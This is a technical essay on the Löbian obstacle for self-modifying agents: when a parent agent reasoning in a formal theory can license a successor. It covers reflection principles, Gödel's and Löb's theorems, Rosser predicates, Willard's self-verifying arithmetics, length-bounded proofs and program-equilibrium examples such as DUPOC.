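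### Restricting agents to "never" goals and deadlines

Designers could keep the required trust low by giving agents only goals of the first two kinds in the table. The parent would then have to prove only one consistency statement about its successor's theory, and false Σ1 theorems of that theory could not lead the parent to license an unsuitable successor.

One objection is that an agent can satisfy many "never" goals by doing nothing. For example, a successor that is switched off will not destroy the world, so the licence would be correct even though the successor would be useless.

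An agent cannot meet every "never" goal by doing nothing. If a reservoir is filling up, an agent that does nothing will let it overflow. A "never" goal can also require regular work. "Every letter gets a reply sooner or later" is Π2, but "every letter gets a reply within seven days" is Π1, because a single letter still unanswered after seven days refutes it. Designers can turn many "always again" goals into "never" goals by setting a time limit for each response. The limit can depend on the letter, such as its length, as long as the agent can calculate it in a bounded time.

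Someone still has to choose the limits. If a deadline is too early, the successor will find no proof that it can meet the deadline and will do nothing, even if it could have succeeded a day later. If the deadline is too late, the successor may delay needlessly. People can use experience to choose a sensible limit for routine work such as answering letters, but they may have no good basis for choosing one for a search that nobody has completed before.

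A deadline can be a limit on the number of successors instead of a date. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a series of agents that can each press a button or leave it to a successor. If each agent leaves it to the next, nobody ever presses it. The commenter observes that some agent will eventually press it if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in an order that does not allow endless postponement, such as a countdown. The first agent starts with the number 10, every successor gets a smaller whole number than its parent had, and an agent with the number 0 has to press the button itself.

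The designers may not need to know the number in advance. Suppose the goal is for the successor to display a number by noon and to press the button within that many days. This goal is decidable because one can simulate the world until noon, read the number, and then simulate that many more days. Consistency is therefore enough, even though the number depends on what the successor has learned by noon. However, the successor might display a number so large that the promise is worthless. The designers could prevent this by setting a maximum, but then they would again be fixing a deadline in advance.

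### What local reflection adds for "never" goals

A parent with a "never" goal might still hope to gain something by accepting local reflection, the full list of sentences □φ → φ for a theory T. In 1986, S. V. Goryachev proved a theorem that describes the gain exactly in terms of repeated consistency statements. Con¹(T) is Con(T), and Conⁿ⁺¹(T) is the statement that T + Conⁿ(T) is consistent. Kogure and Kurahashi write T_ω for T with all these statements added as axioms. Goryachev's theorem is that T with local reflection for T proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as T_ω.

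One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because each consistency statement follows from the one before with the help of a single instance of reflection:

1. The instance □⊥ → ⊥ gives Con¹(T).
2. Suppose Conⁿ(T) has already been derived. Take the instance in which φ is ¬Conⁿ(T): if T proves ¬Conⁿ(T), then ¬Conⁿ(T) is true.
3. But Conⁿ(T) is true, so T does not prove its negation. This means that T + Conⁿ(T) is consistent, which is Conⁿ⁺¹(T).

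The other half is more surprising, because φ can be as complicated as one likes. Suppose someone proves a Π1 sentence π in T with the help of a single instance □φ → φ. The following argument, which T can carry out itself, shows that Con(T) would have been enough:

1. Suppose π is false. The instance implies π, so the instance must be false too. This means that T proves φ, although φ is false.
2. T also proves φ → π, because φ makes the instance true and the instance implies π. So T proves π.
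3. ¬π is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves ¬π.
4. T is therefore inconsistent. So if Con(T) is true, π is true.

If the proof uses k instances of reflection, an extension of this argument shows that Conᵏ(T) is enough. The parent can therefore replace each instance with at most one more consistency statement, whatever the instance is about.

Each repetition of the consistency statement allows another generation of agents. A parent that reasons in PA + Con²(PA) can approve a successor that reasons in PA + Con(PA), which can in turn approve one that reasons in PA. A parent that accepts local reflection for PA, or that reasons in PA_ω, can prove Conⁿ(PA) for any n, so it can start a line of successors of any finite length.

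Neither parent can use this method to approve a successor with its own theory. Kogure and Kurahashi note that PA proves that T with local reflection is consistent if and only if T_ω is consistent. If T_ω is consistent, neither theory proves its own consistency or the other's.

Accepting local reflection repeatedly makes more Π1 sentences provable. Beklemishev (1995), in *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency*, showed that α rounds of local reflection prove the same Π1 sentences as ω^α rounds of consistency, where ω stands for completing all the finite rounds 1, 2, 3, …. One round of local reflection is Goryachev's case. Two rounds correspond to ω² rounds of consistency, which means completing all the finite rounds, starting again from the resulting theory, and repeating this once for every natural number.

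Uniform reflection, which covers formulas with a variable, can give more than local reflection. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) attributes to Ulf Schmerl a similar correspondence over primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA. Over that theory, one round of uniform reflection for Π2 formulas proves the same Π1 sentences as ω rounds for Π1 formulas. Uniform reflection for Π1 formulas is equivalent to consistency.

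PA's stronger induction axioms let a parent go beyond this limit. Suppose the parent reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is 1-consistent, which is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas. If Conⁿ(PA) is true, then adding it to PA produces no contradiction, because it is a Π1 sentence, so Conⁿ⁺¹(PA) is also true. By induction, the parent can prove in a single theorem that Conⁿ(PA) is true for every n. Any contradiction in PA_ω would use only finitely many of these statements, so the parent can conclude that PA_ω is consistent. It can therefore approve a successor that reasons in PA_ω for a "never" goal. A parent with only local reflection for PA cannot do this by proving consistency.

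## What Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem each forbid

A parent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) can approve a successor that reasons in PA, but the successor then has one axiom fewer than its parent. An agent that wants to rewrite its own program without losing anything needs a successor that uses the same theory T. Line 2 of the parent's derivation then becomes a statement that T has to prove about its own proofs, and two theorems limit what T can prove about them:

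- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).
- **Löb's theorem:** if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Kurt Gödel stated his second theorem in 1931 with only a sketch of the proof. According to Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves every sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb's theorem came out of this question, and Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the answer is yes. If T proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

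### Three properties of provability

Löb's proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call derivability conditions:

- **D1:** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A machine can check the proof of φ, and T can reproduce the check as a calculation.
- **D2:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can write one after the other and add the line ψ.
- **D3:** T proves □φ → □□φ. The sentence □φ is Σ1, and T can prove that it proves every true Σ1 sentence.

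D3 is D1 carried out inside T. Kurahashi credits D1 and D2 to Hilbert and Bernays and D3 to Löb.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, such as "the lever opens the valve". The construction behind the liar sentence also yields a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L amounts to "if T proves this very sentence, the lever opens the valve". The proof then runs as follows:

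1. T proves L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), by D2.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by D2 again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T proves □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T proves □φ → φ.
8. T proves L, by the other half of the equivalence.
9. T proves □L, by D1.
10. T proves φ, from lines 7 and 9.

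The same argument applies to any statement T can express. If T proves that the lever opens the valve whenever T has a proof that it does, then T also proves that the lever opens the valve, whether or not it actually does.

### Deriving each theorem from the other

Gödel's second theorem is Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes Löb's result as a generalisation of Gödel's.

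One can also derive Löb's theorem by applying Gödel's theorem to the theory T + ¬φ. Suppose again that T proves □φ → φ, where □ means provability in T.

1. T proves ¬φ → ¬□φ, so T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ.
2. T can prove that if T + ¬φ proves ⊥, then T proves φ. This is the ordinary method of proof by contradiction, stated as a fact about proofs.
3. By lines 1 and 2, T + ¬φ proves that it does not itself prove ⊥. It therefore proves its own consistency.
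4. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent.
5. So T proves φ.

Line 2 is a form of the formalised deduction theorem, which Kurahashi states for finite lists of axioms. Löb's theorem for T thus combines Gödel's second theorem for infinitely many theories, one for each φ.

### Which instances the parent loses

Gödel's theorem for T is enough to rule out the full reflection schema, since □⊥ → ⊥ is one of its instances. It also blocks the less demanding method for "never" goals, in which the parent proves that the successor's theory is consistent and derives line 2 from that. When the successor's theory is T, the parent would have to prove Con(T) in T.

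However, a licence does not need the full schema, and it does not use the instance for ⊥. It uses the instances for b → G. Gödel's theorem for T leaves open the possibility that T proves many of these and lacks Con(T). It also leaves open the possibility that a parent with a "never" goal could establish line 2 without going through consistency. Only Löb's theorem settles these questions. For a consistent T, the result depends on what T can do with b → G itself:

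| What T does with b → G | Does T prove □(b → G) → (b → G)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proves it | Yes | The instance follows from b → G. |
| Refutes it | No | T would then prove Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out. |
| Neither | No | Löb's theorem |

In the middle row, if T proved the instance, it would also prove ¬□(b → G), meaning that T does not prove b → G. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, T would then prove its own consistency.

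The top row does not help the parent much, because the parent does not know in advance which action the successor will take. It needs the instances for all the actions the successor might consider, including those in the other two rows. Proving the instance first would not save the parent work either. Löb's proof shows how to turn any proof of □(b → G) → (b → G) into a proof of b → G, so a parent that has proved the instance needs only routine steps to prove b → G, which is what it wanted the successor to prove.

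When the successor has unboundedly many possible actions, line 2 is the single sentence ∀b (□(b → G) → (b → G)). If T proved this sentence, T would collapse as follows. Let ψ be the sentence ∀b (b → G), "every action the successor takes achieves the goal".

1. T can prove that a proof of ψ yields a proof of b → G for each particular b.
2. Together with line 2 of the derivation, this gives □ψ → ψ.
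3. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ.

In the register example, T would prove that if A0 writes 3 and 5, their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A0 also reasons in T, so its rule would permit it to write 3 and 5. The parent's licence would therefore exclude nothing.

The same limit affects agents that never build a successor. Weaver describes a machine M that has an assistant prove theorems in M's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the sentence M needs before it may act. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it can conclude only □A, that A is provable. It still has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. In another of Weaver's cases, M works without an assistant and finds a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is too long for M to carry out. A designer could let M act on □A directly, but that would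 change M's rule of action, not what M can prove.

### Other definitions of provability

Kurahashi (2025) emphasises in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* that Gödel's second theorem depends on how one writes "provable" and "consistent" in arithmetic. Some formulas are true of exactly the theorems of T but let T prove a version of its own consistency. If a parent could use such a formula in place of □, it might hope to get the missing instances too.

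Andrzej Mostowski gave a simple example. Let M(φ) mean that there is a proof of φ in T that is not a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the extra condition excludes nothing, so M(φ) holds exactly when φ is a theorem of T. T can trivially prove ¬M(0 = 1), because the definition of M excludes every proof of 0 = 1. M satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2, because proofs of φ and of φ → 0 = 1 may both meet the condition while the proof that combines them does not.

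Mostowski's formula does not help the parent. It makes only one more instance provable, the one for 0 = 1, and a licence does not use that instance. Since b → G is not the sentence 0 = 1, T proves that M(b → G) and □(b → G) are equivalent, so Löb's theorem excludes the same instances as before.

### Why no definition gives the full schema

Subtler definitions might do better on other sentences, but none of them can give the full schema. Let P be any predicate that satisfies D1, meaning that T proves P(φ) whenever it proves φ. Suppose that T also proves P(φ) → φ for every sentence φ. The usual construction yields a sentence D for which T proves D ↔ ¬P(D), and T is then inconsistent:

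1. T proves P(D) → D, by the supposition.
2. T proves P(D) → ¬D, by the choice of D.
3. So T proves ¬P(D).
4. So T proves D, again by the choice of D.
5. So T proves P(D), by D1. This contradicts line 3.

The argument uses neither D2 nor D3, and P need not be about proofs. Richard Montague proved a version of it in 1963 for a new predicate added to the language of arithmetic. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) presents Montague's result as a paradox about knowledge. If an agent knows everything it can prove, and the theory asserts, for each sentence, that the sentence is true if the agent knows it, then the theory is inconsistent. A parent therefore cannot avoid the problem by trusting what its successor "knows" instead of what it proves.

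Giving up D1 is not attractive either. If T proves b → G but does not prove P(b → G), a successor with an ordinary proof checker could act on the proof of b → G, but a parent whose trust covers only P could not show that the action is good.

### Rosser's provability predicate

J. Barkley Rosser's predicate shows how much consistency and reflection can differ. R(φ) means that some number codes a proof of φ in T and no number up to that one codes a proof of ¬φ. The "consistency-minded" proofs in the Logic Matters notes use the same idea.

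*Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles* (Kurahashi 2014) lists two basic facts about R for a consistent T. If T proves φ, then PA proves R(φ), and if T refutes φ, then PA proves ¬R(φ). For the second fact, suppose that the number n codes a proof of ¬φ. PA can check each number below n and confirm that none codes a proof of φ, and R does not count proofs of φ coded by numbers larger than n. Since T refutes 0 = 1, PA proves ¬R(0 = 1), which is the consistency of T in Rosser's sense.

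The first fact gives D1, so by the general argument, for some φ, T does not prove R(φ) → φ. One such φ is the sentence D that is equivalent to ¬R(D). Since R(φ) is a Σ1 sentence, D is Π1. With the ordinary □, a proof of consistency would give the parent reflection for all Π1 sentences, but with R it does not.

Suppose a designer builds a Rosser successor, which accepts a proof of b → G only after confirming that no smaller number codes a proof of the opposite. G is the goal that a reservoir never overflows. T cannot prove its own consistency, and if T is inconsistent, a proof that opening some valve keeps the reservoir safe might have a smaller number than the calculation showing an overflow on day 412. The successor would then accept the proof without reaching the calculation. The parent can prove that its successor will not accept a proof of 0 = 1, but this does not rule out an overflow.

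*Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) points out that R must fail at least one of D2 and D3, because T proves the consistency statement for R. Which one fails can depend on the order in which T's proofs are numbered. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that some Rosser predicates satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3.

The numbering of proofs also affects whether T proves a single instance of R(φ) → φ. Kurahashi constructs a Rosser predicate and a sentence φ such that T proves φ ↔ R(φ) but neither proves nor refutes φ. T then proves R(φ) → φ without proving φ, which Löb's theorem forbids for □. For another Rosser predicate, T proves R(φ) → φ only if it proves or refutes φ. A designer can therefore sometimes obtain an extra instance by renumbering the proofs, but this is of little use to a parent that needs the instances for every action.

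The parent could also add R(φ) → φ as an axiom for every φ. This enlarges T, since T does not prove all of these axioms. Kogure and Kurahashi cite Goryachev's result that the enlarged theory is equivalent to T with ordinary local reflection exactly when it proves Con(T). Some Rosser predicates meet this condition, but *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability* shows that for others the new axioms are strictly weaker than ordinary local reflection.

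### How far a new definition can help with a limited class

The general argument concerns the full schema, but a theory can sometimes prove reflection for a limited class of sentences if its axioms are described in an unusual way. *On Reflection Principles* proves that, under a technical condition on T and a set A of sentences, T's axioms can be redescribed so that T proves every instance of reflection for sentences in A. The new description is correct in that T can verify, for each particular sentence, whether it is an axiom. But if A contains all Π1 sentences, the resulting provability predicate cannot be Σ1, because if it were, the sentence D would belong to A. A machine could then no longer confirm the claim "there is a proof" by finding the proof and checking it, which is how the parent knows that its successor has a proof.

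Kurahashi's 2025 paper adds a limit on uniform reflection, which the parent needs when the action is a variable. Let P be a Σ1 predicate that satisfies D1, and suppose T proves that if P holds of "for all x, φ(x)", then P holds of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Then a consistent T does not prove uniform reflection for P, even restricted to Δ0 formulas. The proof again uses D, which one can write as "for all x, δ(x)" with δ(x) in Δ0. Suppose T did prove uniform reflection for Δ0 formulas. T could then prove that if P holds of D, it holds of every case δ(x), so every case is true and D is true. T would thus prove P(D) → D, and the contradiction follows as before.

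For the ordinary □, this limit adds nothing to Gödel's theorem, because uniform reflection for Δ0 formulas is equivalent to consistency. It is useful because it also covers unusual definitions of □. If a definition has this natural property, T cannot prove a general sentence stating that a successor's proofs are reliable, even if the sentence covers only goals with a deadline.

### Willard's self-verifying arithmetics

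Another response is to keep the ordinary meaning of "proof" and weaken the axioms. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) constructs consistent theories that prove their own consistency. These theories do not include PA, so Gödel's theorem in the form above does not apply to them.

Each of Willard's theories has an axiom that refers to itself, roughly "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". One can add such an axiom to any theory, but if the theory includes PA, the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Willard weakens the other axioms enough that the theory remains consistent when this one is added.

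These theories mainly give up the assumption that any two numbers have a product. They express arithmetic through operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs. They can still prove every Π1 theorem of PA, rewritten with these operations. The weakest also give up addition and cannot prove that every number has a next one. These limits matter because Gödel's argument turns proofs into longer proofs with much larger code numbers, and these theories may be unable to prove that the longer proofs exist.

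How much a theory can prove about itself depends on how fast its functions can grow. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) summarises the known results, distinguishing ordinary proofs from semantic tableaux, a restricted method that breaks sentences into their parts and cannot rely on intermediate results as ordinary proofs do.

| Operations that the theory assumes always have a result | What some such theories can prove about themselves |
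|---|---|
| Not even x + 1 | No ordinary proof leads to 0 = 1. |
| x + 1 and x + y, but not x · y | No semantic tableaux proof leads to 0 = 1. |
| x · y as well | In most cases, neither |

The theories can hardly be improved. Robert Solovay proved that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it assumes that every number has a successor and proves the rewritten Π1 theorems of PA.

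Willard proves a variant of Löb's theorem for the weakest of these theories, which do not assume that addition, multiplication or even x + 1 always has a result. If such a theory is consistent and proves the rewritten Π1 theorems of PA, it does not prove ordinary reflection, □φ → φ, for every Π1 sentence φ.

Willard's theories prove only an approximation to ordinary reflection. A number x is "tangible" if it is below some other number by some margin, for example if x < v − 1 for some v. The theory proves that if φ has a proof, then for any tangible x, φ is true when every unbounded "for all" is cut off at x. For example, if the theory proves that the bridge never falls down, the existence of that proof implies, within the theory, that the bridge does not fall before day x. A Σ1 sentence has no unbounded "for all" to cut off, so the theory proves □φ → φ in full for every Σ1 sentence φ.

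This reverses the order of difficulty in PA, where soundness for Π1 sentences is the easiest to obtain because it follows from consistency. Willard's theories prove their own consistency but lack reflection for Π1 sentences, so self-verified consistency does not help a parent agent whose goal is that something never happens.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not use these theories directly, because their parent needs ordinary reflection for b → G whatever the goal is, and a proof of consistency does not supply it. For an "eventually" goal, one of Willard's theories could supply line 2 for one action at a time. But the parent would also have to establish line 1 by reasoning about its successor's program, using a theory that cannot include the assumption that two numbers in the program's memory have a product. If the theory keeps addition, the parent could trust only restricted proofs, such as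 semantic tableaux, and the successor would have to act on those alone. If the parent is to trust ordinary proofs, the theory cannot even include the assumption that every day has a next day.

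## Restricting self-trust to goal sentences or Σ1 sentences

A licence uses only the instances of reflection in which φ is b → G. An obvious remedy is therefore to give the agents a theory that asserts its own soundness only for sentences about the goal, or for some other limited class of sentences.

Such theories are easy to construct. For any class Γ of sentences that a machine can list, let U be T plus the axiom □_U φ → φ for each φ in Γ. The technique behind the liar sentence allows these axioms to refer to U itself. Fallenstein and Soares use the same technique to define a theory that has this axiom for every sentence φ.

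### The trusted sentences become theorems

Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately, so U proves every φ in Γ. Conversely, φ implies □_U φ → φ. U therefore has the same theorems as T with every sentence in Γ added as an axiom. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states more generally that trusting one's own soundness over any class of sentences makes those sentences provable.

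Restricting self-trust to a smaller class of sentences yields fewer new theorems. If those theorems are all true, U is harmless, but a designer who knew they were true could have added them directly.

### Goal sentences only

Let Γ contain the sentence b → G for each action b. U is then T plus all of these sentences, or T plus ∀b (b → G) if the action is a variable. The designer meant to add modest self-trust, but has in effect added the axiom "every action achieves the goal". This collapse need not make U inconsistent, but it means that U licenses every action.

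Suppose the successor A0 can open one of two valves on a reservoir, a drain or an inlet. Let G be the sentence "the reservoir never overflows". Opening the drain ensures that G is true. Opening the inlet makes the reservoir overflow on day 412, and T can prove this. Let c be the sentence "A0 opens the inlet".

1. T proves c → ¬G, by calculation.
2. U proves □_U(c → G) → (c → G). This is one of the new axioms.
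3. U proves c → G, by Löb's theorem.
4. U proves ¬c, from lines 1 and 3.

Lines 1 and 3 are both true if the inlet stays shut, even though they seem to clash. U can therefore conclude that A0 will never open it. But A0's rule requires only a proof of c → G, and line 3 provides one, so the rule permits A0 to open the inlet.

The outcome depends on the order in which A0 looks for proofs. If it starts with the drain, it finds a proof, opens the drain and stops. The inlet stays shut, all the new axioms are true, and U is sound if T is. If A0 starts with the inlet, it finds the proof of c → G and opens the inlet. U can reproduce A0's run as a calculation, so it proves c as well as ¬c. The order of two lines in A0's program therefore determines whether U is sound or inconsistent, and a parent that reasons in U would approve either program.

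In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a theory with self-trust about the goal proves that no action has a lower expected utility than the fallback, which would make the fallback "the worst of all possible policies". A contradiction is harder to avoid in this model because an action has an expected utility whether or not the agent takes it. If T proves that opening the inlet has a lower expected utility than the fallback, U is inconsistent even if the inlet stays shut.

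### Σ1 sentences

A designer might prefer a class of sentences defined only by logical form, so that agents with any "eventually" goal could use the same theory. The Σ1 sentences are the natural choice. They include 0 = 1, because every Δ0 sentence also counts as Σ1, and the self-trust instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(U). U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

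Leaving out 0 = 1 is not enough, because including 2 + 2 = 5 or any other sentence that U refutes also makes U inconsistent. Even if the designer leaves out all such sentences and U is consistent, the class may still contain □_U ⊥, the sentence "U is inconsistent". This sentence is Σ1, and U does not refute it, because refuting it would mean proving Con(U), which a consistent U cannot do. Its instance of reflection is □_U □_U ⊥ → □_U ⊥, meaning that if U proves its own inconsistency, then U is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, U then proves □_U ⊥, which is false because U is consistent.

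One such instance is enough to make a theory unreliable. Let U be PA with only this instance added, which amounts to PA with the axiom □_U ⊥. PA can prove that U is inconsistent if and only if PA is:

- If PA is inconsistent, so is U, because U includes PA.
- If U is inconsistent, PA refutes the added axiom □_U ⊥. But □_U ⊥ is then a true Σ1 sentence, so PA also proves it. PA is therefore inconsistent.

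So U is PA + ¬Con(PA), the theory of the successor that waits forever for its machine to halt.

The designer could also leave out □_U ⊥, but the remaining sentences may conflict with each other. For example, "The phone rings some day, and Ann is the first caller" is Σ1, and so is the same sentence about Bob. T may be unable to refute either. If U trusts itself about both, it proves both and is again inconsistent.

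### Π1 sentences

The corresponding class for "never" goals is Π1. Soundness for Π1 sentences is equivalent to consistency, so a theory that proves its own soundness for all Π1 sentences also proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

Removing the refutable sentences helps even less for Π1 than it did for Σ1. Con(U) is a Π1 sentence, and U refutes it only if U proves its own inconsistency. If Con(U) stays in the class, U proves □_U Con(U) → Con(U), and so proves Con(U) by Löb's theorem. U is then inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, whereas for Σ1 the instance for □_U ⊥ gave only a false theorem.

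### Limiting the length of proofs

Self-trust can also depend on the length of a proof instead of its subject. Let □_n φ mean "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols". For any particular n and φ, T proves □_n φ → φ without new axioms:

- If φ has such a proof, T proves φ, and the conditional follows.
- If φ has no such proof, T can confirm this by checking every string of up to n symbols. It then refutes □_n φ, and the conditional follows again.

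With n fixed, this covers every action at once, because only finitely many sentences b → G fit into n symbols. A parent that reasons in T can therefore approve a successor that also reasons in T, as long as the successor's checker rejects any proof longer than, say, a million symbols. The parent is then trusting proofs in its own theory, and this does not cause a collapse.

The difficulty is the length of the parent's own proof. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) explains that even a very weak theory can prove that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, by checking them all. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 strings of length 100. T can give a shorter proof by using a truth predicate for a limited class of sentences, since a short proof contains only short formulas. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*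 (2026) states that the length of this shorter proof is polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

The proof cannot be very short, however. Harvey Friedman showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports a stronger lower bound, roughly n/log² n, for one proof system. The argument adapts Gödel's:

1. Let δ(m) be a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of at most m symbols".
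2. If δ(m) had such a proof, it would be false, and T could refute it by checking the proof. So if T is consistent, any proof of δ(m) has more than m symbols.
3. The check in step 2 has a length polynomial in m. T can therefore derive δ(m) in a short proof from the statement that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, where n is some power of m.
4. A proof of that statement cannot be much shorter than m, because adding the short derivation would give a proof of δ(m).

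This matters if the parent also has a length limit. If, for example, establishing trust in proofs of n symbols takes n² symbols, a parent with a limit of a million could approve a successor with a limit of 1,000, which could approve one with a limit of 31. The lower bound also restricts how far a successor's limit can exceed its parent's. In the proof system with the n/log² n bound, a parent that must rule out contradictions in its successor's proofs can approve a limit larger than its own by at most a factor of about the square of a logarithm.

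Approving a successor with a stronger theory may require even longer proofs. Pudlák conjectured that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that, if similar conjectures hold, someone who accepts only a system weaker than PA could prove the absence only of contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself.

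### When the limit can grow

A parent may not know its successor's limit on proof length, because the successor might add memory to itself or each generation might accept longer proofs than the last. The parent then needs ∀n (□_n φ → φ), where the limit n is a variable. Since every proof has some length, this sentence is equivalent to □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

The bounds on proof length show how large the difference is between proving a statement for each n and proving it for all n. Suppose T had one proof that, for all n, no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. T could then prove the statement for any particular n by substituting that number into the general proof. The length of the resulting proof would grow only like the logarithm of n, because large numbers have few digits (a million has seven). This length eventually falls below the lower bound n^ε,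 so no consistent T can have the general proof, as Gödel's second theorem also implies.

It might still seem that a limit protects the successor. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that opening the inlet achieves the goal, but perhaps that proof is too long for the successor to accept. Critch (2016) ruled this out for large limits with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state it for a formula φ(k) in which k is also the length limit:

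- Suppose that, for some number k₁, T proves "for every k > k₁, □_k φ(k) → φ(k)".
- Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Let φ(k) be the sentence "if the successor with limit k opens the inlet, the reservoir never overflows". If the parent could prove in a single theorem that successors with large limits are right about φ(k), then every successor whose limit exceeds k₂ could find a proof, within its own limit, that permits it to open the inlet.

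The proof is short enough because we need to write Löb's argument only once, with k as a variable. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so for large k the resulting proof has far fewer than k symbols. The separate proofs for each fixed n do not lead to the same collapse, because Critch's theorem requires one proof that covers all large k.

The bounded theorem also depends on how many symbols T needs to confirm that a given proof exists. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) assume that this number is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a polynomial bound for a specific system that extends PA, and this bound is enough for the result.

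Neither version specifies how large k₂ is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses a closely related open problem: how long can the shortest proof of φ be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols? Levine writes that an explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Such estimates would help a designer see which limits are large enough for the collapse to occur.

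### Programs that make the trusted sentence true

Löb's theorem can also be useful, since it lets T prove φ whenever T proves □φ → φ. T can sometimes prove this implication without any trust axiom, because a program makes φ true whenever it finds a proof of φ.

Critch, Dennis and Russell's example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their program, DUPOC(k), reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate. When DUPOC(k) plays a copy of itself, each program seems to wait for the other. Most computer science graduate students who were asked guessed that DUPOC(k) would defect against its copy.

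DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for large k. T can prove from the code that if there is a short enough proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy, DUPOC(k) will find the proof and cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists. A companion program, CUPOD(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, it defects against its copy. In both cases, Löb's theorem implies the outcome that the program produces when it finds a proof of that outcome, good or bad.

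A simple model applies this to successors. An endless series of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, all reason in PA. Agent n has three options:

- **Quit** gives a payoff of 0.
- **Explode** gives a payoff of −10.
- **Continue** gives 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent gets.

If every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2, and agent n gets 2¹⁻ⁿ. To choose an action, an agent goes through a list of tests, starting with the highest payoffs. In each test, it checks whether PA proves that a certain action gives at least a certain payoff. It takes the action in the first test that succeeds.

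Suppose every agent first tests whether continuing gives slightly less than the full total, such as 1.9 for agent 0. Let φ be the sentence "every agent continues".

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then PA proves that continuing gives agent n the full total, which is more than its first test requires.
3. So every agent's first test succeeds, and every agent continues.

This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. PA then proves φ by Löb's theorem, and the agents do continue. Each agent can rely on the next without assuming that PA's theorems are true.

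A small change to the tests destroys this trust. Suppose agent n + 1 first tests whether PA proves that exploding gives at least −5. Exploding gives −10, so the test fails if PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this false claim, and agent n + 1 would explode. To show that the test fails, agent n would have to prove Con(PA), which it cannot do in PA. It therefore cannot prove that continuing gives more than 2⁻ⁿ − 10, which is at most −9. If its list includes a payoff above −9 but no higher than 0, the first test to succeed will be one for quitting, so agent n quits even though agent n + 1 would not have exploded.

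A false test does not always have this effect. Suppose each agent first tests whether quitting gives some positive payoff, and then whether continuing gives that same payoff. If PA were inconsistent, the next agent would quit, and agent n would still get 2⁻ⁿ for continuing. As long as agent n tests for a payoff of no more than 2⁻ⁿ, a similar use of Löb's theorem shows that all the agents continue. The outcome therefore depends on how an agent would behave if PA were inconsistent, even though PA is consistent.

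A length limit could remove the danger of the exploding test. If agent n + 1 looked only for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols in that test, agent n could prove that the test would fail. But agent n's own limit would have to be large enough for that proof, which brings back the earlier problem of limits that have to grow from one generation to the next.

### Trusting a different theory

These restrictions fail because □ refers to the same theory that contains the trust axioms. A parent can avoid this by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. If the successor reasons in T, the parent can reason in T plus the axioms □_T(b → G) → (b → G) for the successor's actions b. Löb's theorem does not turn these axioms into proofs of b → G.

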